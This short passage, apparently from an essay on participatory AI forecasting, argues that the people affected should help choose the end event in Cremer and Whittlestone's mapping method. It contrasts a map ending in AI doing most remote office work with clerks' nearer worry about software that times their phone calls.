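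Citizens would have the most influence if they took part before the experts started. Cremer and Whittlestone's method requires someone to choose the event at the end of the map, and they suggest that the people affected could help identify it. Anna, Ben and Clara drew a map that ends with AI doing most remote office work because that was the researcher's question. The city's clerks might be more worried about software that times every phone call they make, which would require a different map. Such software could arrive years earlier without replacing any of them.
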